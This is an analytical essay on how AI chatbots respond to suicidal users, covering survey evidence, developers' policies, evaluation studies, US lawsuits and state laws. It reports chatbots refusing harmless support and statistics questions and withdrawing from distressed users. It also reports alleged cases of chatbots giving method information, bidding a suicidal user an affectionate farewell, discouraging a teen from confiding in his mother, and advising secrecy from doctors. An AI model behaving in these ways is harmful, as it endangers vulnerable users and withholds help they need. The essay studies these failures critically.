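The best-known evidence that talking to an assistant can prevent suicide comes from a survey of people who used Replika, a companion app. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the app for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that Replika had "almost certainly" been solely responsible for stopping them on at least one occasion.

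The number of people who volunteered this is impressive, and we have no reason to think they were insincere. But they were judging what would have happened without the app, which nobody can observe, and the study had no comparison group of similar students who did not use Replika. Maples and colleagues invited people from a list of the app's users and gave each a $20 gift card, so those who had given it up after a bad experience were less likely to take part, and anyone who had died could not. The survey therefore had no way to count the people Replika had failed. In the paper's abstract, Maples and colleagues make a weaker claim about the same 30 people, that Replika halted their suicidal *thoughts*.

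The survey is also weak evidence on whether support works better than a hotline number, because Replika provided both. In late 2021, when the students answered, the app immediately referred anyone who used certain words about depression, suicide or abuse to a crisis line. It also used scripts written by clinical psychologists for common therapeutic conversations. Current assistants use much more capable models, which may handle these conversations better or worse.

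Many respondents valued the app for more ordinary reasons, commonly that it was always available and did not judge them. About half described it as a friend or companion. Among the 30, 37% said it had stimulated their relationships with other people, 13% said it had displaced them, and the rest did not say. Over a third of all respondents reported no benefit, and one felt dependent on the app for their mental health. The survey gives good reason to study supportive conversations properly and some reason to be wary of ending them abruptly.

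### Would more liability produce more refusals?

Miers and Yeh cite the Replika survey in arguing that lawmakers should reduce providers' liability. They say no provider can prevent every suicide, so if providers are liable for any conversation later linked to one, their safest course is to send everybody to a hotline or stop talking. They think California's new chatbot law encourages this. They also fear that providers would invest less in detecting distress. They suggest that lawmakers consider a liability shield like Section 230, the American law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post.

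Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports them with history. Before Section 230, an American court had left services that moderated their users' posts more exposed to claims than services that did not. English law has a similar problem, because someone who tries to help, as Dobinson did, may take on a duty that a passer-by would not have. Techdirt adds that about half of people who die by suicide had denied suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks or month. If doctors often cannot tell who is in danger, it seems harsh to penalise a chatbot company for failing to.

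The argument against a liability shield is familiar from product liability. One of Techdirt's readers wrote that if a physical object occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves, shops would stop selling it at once and its maker would be sued, however useful other customers found it. A shield would also remove much of a provider's financial incentive to test its safeguards, and could leave a bereaved family with no remedy even after a serious and avoidable failure. Techdirt acknowledges that less liability may sound like a gift to companies already behaving irresponsibly, but replies that a shield need only cover thoughtful attempts to help, and could still stop chatbots from posing as therapists.

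Neither side has measured how liability changes what assistants say. Miers and Yeh draw on the example of social media, where they say regulatory pressure led companies to hide discussions of suicide and people moved to less supervised places. Their warning is reasonable, but a forum that deletes a post is in a different position from a provider whose own product is answering. OpenAI introduced its trusted-contact feature when families were already suing providers, so the threat of a lawsuit does not always make a company withdraw. However, this is only one company, and we cannot know what it would have done if it had been protected from liability.

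How a provider responds to suicidal users may depend on what it would be liable for. If it could be liable whenever a user died after a conversation, it would have a strong reason to avoid talking to suicidal users. If it were instead liable for supplying method information to someone who had just said they wanted to die, it could avoid that risk by leaving the information out, and could keep talking. It would not have to predict who was going to attempt suicide, because the user would already have disclosed the danger. A court could also treat abandoning such a user as a failure of care, in which case a bare refusal would no longer be safe for the provider.

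## What do developers' rules require, and what do assistants do?

Developers have to decide how their assistants will answer suicidal users before anyone has run trials to show which replies work best. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents about how they want their models to behave, and other developers have published shorter policies. Clinicians and independent researchers have tested what the models write, and it often differs from what the developer wanted.

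### OpenAI's rules

The *Model Spec*'s ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is one of its root rules, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as "mostly prohibitive". Like much of the criminal law, these rules firmly forbid a fairly small number of things and leave most other behaviour to defaults. If two root rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to "default to inaction", which is where the document relies most openly on a distinction between acting and omitting.

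The instruction could have an odd result if an assistant can send messages and a user says they are in immediate danger of harming themselves. One root rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, and another forbids it to share private information without authorisation. If those rules conflict, inaction means telling nobody. OpenAI probably did not have this case in mind, but that is the result of reading the instruction literally.

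OpenAI does require the model to act in other places. Under its rule on imminent harm, an assistant should warn people of a danger it can detect, even if they have not asked. In one example, a user on a video call walks away from a pan on a lit stove. The assistant should stay silent at first, because the danger is unclear, but once black smoke appears OpenAI marks silence as a violation. OpenAI therefore expects more of its model than English law expects of a stranger, who would not be punished for watching the same pan and keeping quiet.

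The model must speak but not take over. In another example, a frightened user reports that someone is hanging around outside their home, and the assistant replies that it is contacting the police. OpenAI labels this "overstepping" and prefers a reply that tells the user to call the emergency services. Neither example concerns suicide, but OpenAI's trusted-contact feature divides the work similarly, since the company's reviewers, not the model, decide whether to alert somebody.

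OpenAI also expects the model to notice a risk of suicide that the user has only implied. In one of its examples, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item. OpenAI counts a reply that offers sympathy and then suggests some shops as a violation. It wants the model to respond to much weaker evidence than a criminal court would need. Woolf's ordinary distributor could have sold the item without committing an offence, and his supplier who had read the letter had seen a plain statement of intent.

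An assistant can ask a user whose intent is unclear whether they are safe without breaking the rule on illegal activity, under which the model should never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to help them. Suicide is not illegal in England, and the question is for the user's benefit, even though the answer may well change what the assistant does next.

In December 2025, OpenAI added stricter principles for users under 18. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists self-harm among the subjects that need extra care, along with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. According to SQ Magazine, the company has committed to putting teenagers' safety first even when this limits what the product can do.

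### From refusing to safe completion

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to either comply with a request or refuse it. This worked for requests that were plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, but a suicidal person may ask for several things at once. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a newer approach, *safe completion*, in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to the rest where it safely can.

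Suppose the late-night user asks in one message for method information and for help telling their sister how bad things have become. A model that could only comply or refuse would have to answer both requests or neither. A safe completion leaves out the method information and helps the user talk to their sister, which may be the most useful thing an assistant could do that night.

Safe completion is similar to supportive withholding, but it only determines which parts of a request the model answers. It does not guarantee that the reply asks about safety or invites the user to keep talking. If the user asks only for method information, no part of the request is safe to answer, so OpenAI has to rely on its separate guidance about supporting people in distress to prevent a bare refusal.

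Partial answers are also harder to check than refusals, because a reviewer has to decide which parts were dangerous for that particular user. A request can look harmless until the reviewer knows what the user said earlier, possibly in a different conversation.

For this reason OpenAI introduced *safety summaries* in 2026. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant to a serious safety concern. This is as if the society in *Able* had kept a member's letter on file and reread it when the next order arrived. The notes partly make up for the assistant not having access to a person's history, but they also create a record of some of the most private things a user types. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so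 some presumably contained mistakes.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith list a few *hard constraints*, things Claude must never do whatever anyone tells it, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Self-harm is not on the list. The hard constraints only forbid actions, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. But Askell and Carlsmith add that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects.

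English law recognises a duty to help in only a few situations, whereas Anthropic considers an unhelpful reply to have a downside in any conversation.

*Avoiding harm*, a chapter in an unofficial online copy of the constitution, makes two distinctions that affect how Claude handles information about self-harm methods. It treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that Claude facilitates through "the free actions of a third party". It also holds behaviour that nobody asked for (*uninstructed*) to a higher standard than behaviour that a user or business requested (*instructed*).

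Neither distinction fits a suicidal user well. The user, not a third party, acts on method information, and it is doubtful how free that decision is in a crisis. The law of homicide also treats a person's free decision as limiting someone else's responsibility, as in *Kennedy*, but the offence of assisting suicide does not. The distinction about instructions is even further from English law. It makes method information less objectionable if the user asked for it, whereas in Woolf's example the member's request made the supplier guilty, because it revealed what the booklet was for.

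Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to apply such distinctions mechanically. Their other considerations include the severity and reversibility of the harm, which both weigh heavily against giving method information. But they also ask how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available, and whether the only people at risk have consented. English judges have given these points less weight. Woolf held that the information's public availability was no defence, and *Brown* limits how far consent excuses injury. The irreversibility of death ought to be decisive, but the constitution leaves Claude to reach that conclusion.

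The constitution is firmer about a duty to help. Claude should direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business has instructed. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's separate detection system can also show a banner with sources of help. Anthropic gets these contacts from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, so a user in Japan sees a different service from one in the UK.

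### Google and Meta

Google's published policy is closer to bare refusal. In a February 2026 comparison, Saltz and Leibowicz found that it covers self-harm under the heading of dangerous activities. If Google's system rates a message as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini directs the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. OpenAI instructs its models never to quit such a conversation. Google's policy therefore includes a positive duty, but Gemini meets it just by showing the resources.

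A company can easily test whether its product follows a rule like Google's, and a model that stops talking cannot go on to say something harmful. But the rule may also end conversations with people who were not asking for method information, such as someone who wants to know what to say to a suicidal brother.

Meta's position is different because other companies can build products on its Llama models. Meta forbids them to use the models for suicide or self-harm, and offers a separate safety model that can identify and block replies that enable or encourage either. Those companies decide whether to use the safety model, and they largely hold the duty of care for their products.

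### Thirty questions and three chatbots

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. OpenAI usually writes the *Model Spec* to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that those models do not yet fully follow it. One reason is that training cannot cover every situation.

In August 2025 Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and colleagues published a study of how three chatbots answered 30 questions about suicide. The questions covered policy and statistics, the process of an attempt, and therapeutic help, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. Each question's average rating put it in one of five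 categories, from very low to very high risk.

McBain and colleagues then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times, producing 9,000 replies in all, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). Asking repeatedly was sensible because a model may answer a question once and refuse it the next time.

The chatbots generally did well with questions at both ends of the scale and were less consistent in between. Saltz and Leibowicz describe important exceptions. Gemini was the least willing to answer questions about suicide. It would not directly say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, although the clinicians had rated that question as very low risk. ChatGPT declined to answer any of the therapeutic questions directly, including one asking for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.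 Yet ChatGPT and Claude tended to answer questions about how lethal different methods are, which the researchers found particularly worrying.

ChatGPT was therefore too cautious about support and not cautious enough about method information. A general preference for inaction cannot explain both mistakes. The models may have responded to how a question sounded. A question about lethality can sound like a request for public-health statistics, while a question about support sounds as though it comes from someone in danger. If so, their answers depended too little on what the reader could do with the information.

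The researchers asked each question on its own and measured whether the chatbot answered directly, so the study could not show how the same chatbot would treat someone who had just said they wanted to die. The companies have since replaced the models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. McBain and colleagues' criticism of "hard stops" is still relevant, though. They thought that sending someone to a hotline and saying nothing more might be beneficial, but could also be "a missed opportunity".

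### Do models keep the conversation open?

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied support more directly. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees in the United States to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI. There were five clients, each with seven messages. Each message disclosed one risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression or a previous attempt, and the clients disclosed the same risk factors in different orders.

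The therapists put prepared statements into their own words, then marked each of the 829 replies against the checklist that Santos and colleagues had used.

| What a good reply does | How often the model did it |
|---|---|
| Expresses empathy or concern | Nearly always |
| Encourages the client to seek help | Nearly always |
| Names a specific resource | 41% of replies |
| Invites the client to keep talking | 14% of replies |
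| Explicitly acknowledges the risk | An estimated 27% of the time for past suicidal thoughts and 85% for past self-harm, if disclosed in the first message |

The model became less likely to invite clients to continue as the conversations went on. By the seventh and last message, it was only 16% as likely to do so as it had been at the start. If the client disclosed past self-harm in that message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%. As clients disclosed more reasons for concern, the model therefore became less likely to invite them to keep talking, even though it became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

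Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal, and argue that it could feel like rejection to someone who had turned to a chatbot because they could not tell anyone else. They do not quite show that the disclosures caused it. The number of risk factors always rose with the number of messages, and there was no comparison conversation about an ordinary subject, in which the model might also have stopped inviting replies. Only one therapist marked each reply. None of the risk factors was a request for method information, so the study does not show whether the model would have withheld it.

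The model was also a research system, so the exact rates may not apply to popular chatbots. But Santos and colleagues had tested six better-known models with single messages and found that few consistently kept the conversation open. In November 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI responded better to explicit statements but missed warning signs that appeared gradually. It rated the risk of using them for teenagers' mental-health support as unacceptable.

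### What newer models do

Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that by August 2026 leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, one of the most obvious failures. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, found this by simulating more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

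However, most models still helped too readily with suicide-related tasks, such as writing a farewell note, when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, a model would urge the user to seek help and then, in the same reply, provide the harmful material they had asked for. That was an improvement on older models, which were more likely to provide it without expressing concern. But, as with the booklet in *Able*, mentioning a source of help does not make up for the rest of the content.

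The problem with farewell notes was already known. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT to help her write one, as her mother described in a newspaper article. ChatGPT did not encourage her to end her life, but it also did not report the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do.

A farewell note might help someone complete their preparations for suicide even if it contains no method information or encouragement, so a provider that checked replies only for those two things would let it through. OpenAI's ban on "enabling" self-harm seems broad enough to cover such a note. The *Model Spec* lets models edit or translate some sensitive text that users supply, but that exception does not override other prohibitions. Banning all writing about suicide would be a mistake, because novelists and bereaved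 relatives have good reasons to ask for help. The assistant has to connect the request with what the user has disclosed, and Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models are not good at detecting this.

OpenAI has reported progress on that problem. In May 2026 it said its changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests that spanned several conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In the second case, most replies would still be unsafe.

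Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports that accompany its new models, show that newer models do not always respond better to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of Anthropic's longer test conversations on these subjects, compared with 64% for the earlier Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had also updated its grading. But when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that some of their responses had become worse.

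Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems by changing Claude.ai's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A business that builds a different product on the same model can write its own system prompt, so its users may not benefit from the correction. Such a business cannot safely assume that the model behaves as well in its product as it does on Claude.ai.

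Later results also suggest that Claude models now err more often by answering too much than by refusing too much. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Opus 5 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic thought its replies were too long and detailed in some *harm-reduction* conversations, which aim to make a risky activity less dangerous. These findings cover many subjects besides self-harm, so they show a general tendency, not how often either model gives method information to a suicidal user.

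Safeguards have also weakened in long conversations and when users have reframed their requests, as Saltz and Leibowicz report.

### What the scores leave out

A low over-refusal rate does not show that an assistant has stopped abandoning people. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as the question about suicide statistics that Gemini would not answer. A request for method information from someone who wants to die is not harmless, so a model could answer every such request with one sentence and a link and still have a perfect over-refusal score.

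A score for avoiding harmful replies has the same weakness, because a bare refusal contains no method information. Together, the two scores can show that a model answers harmless questions and withholds dangerous information, but not whether it supports the person it refuses. Judd and colleagues' checklist has the opposite gap, since a reply could acknowledge the risk, express concern, name a helpline, invite further conversation and still include the method information.

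OpenAI's figures count how often a model gave "the intended safe response", which could include both withholding and support. A single percentage does not show which was missing when a reply failed. To show whether its models follow the *Model Spec*, OpenAI would need to report separately how often they gave method information and how often they ended or changed the conversation. Separate figures would also let outsiders compare ChatGPT with Gemini, whose published policy is to stop.

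For now, companies do much of this testing on their own models and by their own standards. Participants at the Partnership on AI workshop in March 2026, including staff from several AI companies, broadly agreed that this was not enough and that the industry needed shared tests. According to Axios, Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools publicly by the end of 2026, which would let other researchers run similar conversations with each new model.

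## How are courts and regulators applying these ideas to chatbots?

Most court cases about chatbots and suicide so far are American claims for damages, in which the family does not have to prove that anyone intended the death. The family's lawyers still have to say what the company did wrong, and they usually plead acts and omissions together as product defects. Judges have mostly ruled on whether these claims may go ahead, and have decided very little about whether they are true. Legislatures in some American states have gone further by requiring certain chatbots to respond in a particular way when a user mentions suicide.

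### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in the spring of 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the family has to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The parents did not make a separate claim for assisting or encouraging suicide, although they allege both.

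| What the parents allege | Act or omission | Closest idea in English law |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave Adam method information | Act | Assistance |
| ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother | Act | Encouragement, or interfering with someone else's help |
| OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent on it | Act, before the conversations began | Creating a danger |
| OpenAI did not warn users or parents of the risks | Omission | The duty of a person who has created a danger |
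| ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone | Omission | A duty to act, if there is one |

Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, an American firm, asked whether it would matter that ChatGPT was answering Adam's questions rather than volunteering advice. They thought one could argue that giving information on request differs from inciting someone. English law forbids both when intentional, and in *Able* the reader's request made Woolf's supplier guilty.

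The design allegations concern ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its human-like manner, its tendency to affirm what users feel and its constant availability. The survey of Replika users showed that people value some of these features. A court could hardly condemn availability alone, so the parents will probably have to show how the features worked together in Adam's conversations.

The omissions in the last row come from news reports of the complaint, in which the parents say ChatGPT took no emergency step after Adam disclosed a suicide attempt, even though OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages. If this were the whole case, OpenAI could compare itself to the stranger who watches a child drown. But the parents also plead a defective design, which connects the omission to OpenAI's act of supplying a product that detected danger and carried on. This reasoning resembles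 *Miller*, where the defendant had a duty to deal with the fire because he had started it.

The two omissions in that row call for different remedies. If a court blamed OpenAI for not ending the conversation, other providers would have a reason to cut off suicidal users. If it blamed OpenAI for not alerting anyone, they would have a reason to build something like the trusted-contact feature.

### OpenAI's answer

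OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

The referrals are evidence that ChatGPT did not simply leave Adam without help, but they don't rebut the allegation that it also gave him information about methods. The society's booklet in *Able* mentioned Samaritans too. A hundred referrals also suggest that the system had detected the danger many times.

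Adam's history makes causation harder to prove, because he might have died without the conversations. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's independent act, with exceptions, much as the House of Lords treated the drug user's decision in *Kennedy*. But OpenAI itself says Adam had told ChatGPT about this history. Like the member who wrote to the society, he had disclosed the danger before he received the replies his parents complain about.

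*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". The company's terms forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm. Such use is hard to call unforeseeable now that OpenAI has estimated how many people show signs of suicidal intent each week. But OpenAI published that estimate after Adam died, so his parents may need evidence of what it knew earlier. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), which concerns another case against OpenAI, notes that a claim for failure to warn depends on which risks the defendant knew about.

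OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product. Its filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a court agreed, the strict liability claims would probably fail and the parents would have to prove negligence.

### Garcia: product, speech and immunity

The first ruling on such claims came in *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024.

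Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports her allegation that the chatbot asked her son whether he "had a plan" for suicide. A helpline volunteer might ask the same question to judge the danger and get help. According to Epstein Becker Green, the chatbot allegedly then told him that a worry he expressed was no reason to hold back. If so, the fault was in how the chatbot responded to his answer, and a provider should not conclude from the case that its assistant must never ask about a plan.

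In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, a stage at which an American judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy, so she made no finding about what caused the boy's death. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* quotes Ms Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, as saying the judge had recognised "a grieving mother's right to access the courts", which fairly describes how far the ruling went.

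Judge Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expression in it. That distinction makes it easier to sue over a design that keeps lonely teenagers talking than over a particular sentence. English criminal law has nearly the opposite emphasis, since a sentence containing information about methods is the clearest example of assistance and the product's design hardly matters. A family could argue that a missing safeguard is a defect, and a court would then have to decide whether the claim was really about the chatbot's words.

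The judge left the free-speech question open. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but that the judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Some news reports said she had rejected the First Amendment defence, which overstates the ruling. Even if a higher court decides that the output is speech, a state could still punish words that instruct someone in suicide methods, on the reasoning of the Minnesota judges in *Melchert-Dinkel*, although encouragement would be better protected.

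The parties in *Garcia* told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the allegations were true.

Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion, but OpenAI has in *Raine*. The statute prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that the statute does not apply because OpenAI is itself the publisher of what ChatGPT writes. This seems right for a reply the model composed, although it is an academic's opinion and not a ruling.

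### Thirty-three suits in San Francisco

In February 2026 a California judge, Stephen Murphy, brought together 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them. His order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is purely procedural. OpenAI supported the arrangement, but the Raines opposed it. By 1 December the number of coordinated suits had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused delusions rather than a death.

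Four families among the early plaintiffs argued *negligence per se*, which lets a plaintiff use the breach of a statute to establish carelessness. They relied on a section of California's penal code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Relying on that section makes assistance and encouragement issues in a civil case, but it also raises the problem of intent again, because the families may have to show that somebody acted deliberately. The Raines avoided that difficulty by not pleading the statute.

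One of the four cases concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Early one morning he told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot answered with an affectionate farewell, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If the transcript is accurate, the reply was almost pure encouragement, and a filter that looked only for method information would have let it through.

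The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is harder to classify. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing his father, alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Philosophers have discussed such ideas for centuries without encouraging anyone to die, so the father will have to show that ChatGPT did more than discuss them. His son's age will matter a great deal.

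KQED said on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The San Francisco order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it caused any of these deaths, or whether Section 230 protects OpenAI.

### What the states allege

The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents.

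The states allege, among other harms, that ChatGPT promoted suicide, assisted with it and failed to discourage it. These allegations cover encouragement, assistance and omission, but a deception claim does not require choosing between them, because the wrong is the company's statement that the product was safe. A dangerous answer or a failure to help a user at risk could each be evidence that the statement was false.

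These suits therefore hold a provider to what it has advertised. This obligation is a little like the duty the Court of Appeal mentioned in *Evans*, which arises when a person's offer of help leads others to rely on it. A company that promised nothing would be safer from this kind of claim, however badly its assistant treated a suicidal user.

### Failing to tell anyone

The clearest omission claims come from cases about violence. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits against OpenAI in April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), they say the company was negligent because it flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not report her to the authorities. They also allege that ChatGPT was defective.

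Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a separate claim about a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that the company had no way to foresee the attack and was not legally obliged to alert anybody. If the Tumbler Ridge families are right about the flagged account, OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance in their case. It could still argue that knowing about a danger does not create a duty to prevent it, which is also the starting point in English law.

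California's Supreme Court made a well-known exception in *Tarasoff* (1976), holding that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient has threatened. The Tumbler Ridge families might argue that a company that reviews alarming conversations is like a therapist, and OpenAI might reply that it does not treat patients.

Even if the families win, that would not necessarily create a duty to report suicidal users. The victims of a shooting don't know about the threat and cannot protect themselves, which is a strong reason for breaking a confidence. A suicidal user knows about the danger, may have told the assistant because it seemed private, and might stop talking if it reported every suicidal user.

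Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a temporary court order of 13 April that required OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her. Locking the account may protect the person an alleged stalker is pursuing, but the same step would leave a suicidal user alone.

### A medicine the user stopped taking

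In the epilepsy case, the user's own conduct was an omission. Bowen Wan, a software engineer, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI in California on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine, which they describe as practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They also allege that it advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). No court has yet tested the claim that stopping the medicine contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

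A competent adult may stop taking a medicine, so if we sorted cases by what the user did, Ms Wan's would fall on the permitted side of the distinction in *Pretty*, along with that of a patient who refuses a ventilator. Nothing in these reports suggests that she wanted to die, so the law on assisting suicide would not apply either.

Her parents, however, are complaining about two things ChatGPT did, drawing up a schedule and recommending secrecy, and both are acts. The doctors who switched off Ms B's ventilator were ending treatment she had refused, and a court had examined her capacity before they did so. ChatGPT was advising the daughter about her treatment, and if it told her to conceal the change, it also kept away the people best able to notice that something was wrong. A patient's right to refuse stops others from treating her against her will, but it does not excuse someone who gives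 her dangerous advice.

An assistant could have respected Ms Wan's choice while telling her that stopping could be dangerous and urging her to speak to her doctor first. A safeguard that responds only to talk of suicide would probably not have prompted this advice.

### American laws that require a response

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to *companion chatbots*, roughly those capable of meeting a person's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Operators may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, they must also refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line.

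The operator must also publish its protocol, and from July 2027 it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals it made. A person injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The ban on content is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a reply that asks a user whether they are thinking about suicide, as well as one that explains a method. A sensible court would probably read it as covering only harmful content, but a cautious operator might avoid both kinds of reply anyway. This gives some support to Miers and Yeh's fear that the law will encourage providers to refer people to a hotline and do nothing more.

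New York's "AI companion" law took effect on 5 November 2025. As Epstein Becker Green explains, operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service. The law covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

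A general-purpose assistant may fall outside that definition if it only answers what users ask. If its provider trains it to ask users how they are feeling, it comes closer to meeting the definition, much as Dobinson's attempts to help counted against her. But the resulting duty in New York is light, so avoiding it would be a poor reason to train an assistant not to ask.

Texas took a different approach in June 2025, when it forbade anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, including suicide. The word "intentionally" makes this close to the English offence and gives it the same weakness, since an ordinary provider does not intend to encourage self-harm.

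Other states have restricted chatbots that act as therapists. Nevada forbids providers to claim that an AI system can offer professional mental-health care, and Illinois forbids the use of AI in therapeutic communication with clients. Illinois also restricts the use of AI to detect emotions or mental states in therapy, whereas New York requires operators of AI companions to look for suicidal thoughts. The two laws cover different services, but a company whose product falls between a companion and a therapist may struggle to tell which approach to follow.

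### The gap in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, requires online services to deal with illegal content. The Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share its output, but generally not one that only writes its own replies to one person. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots posing similar risks can therefore face different rules. In the late-night conversation, Ofcom's power to act might depend on whether the assistant could search the web.

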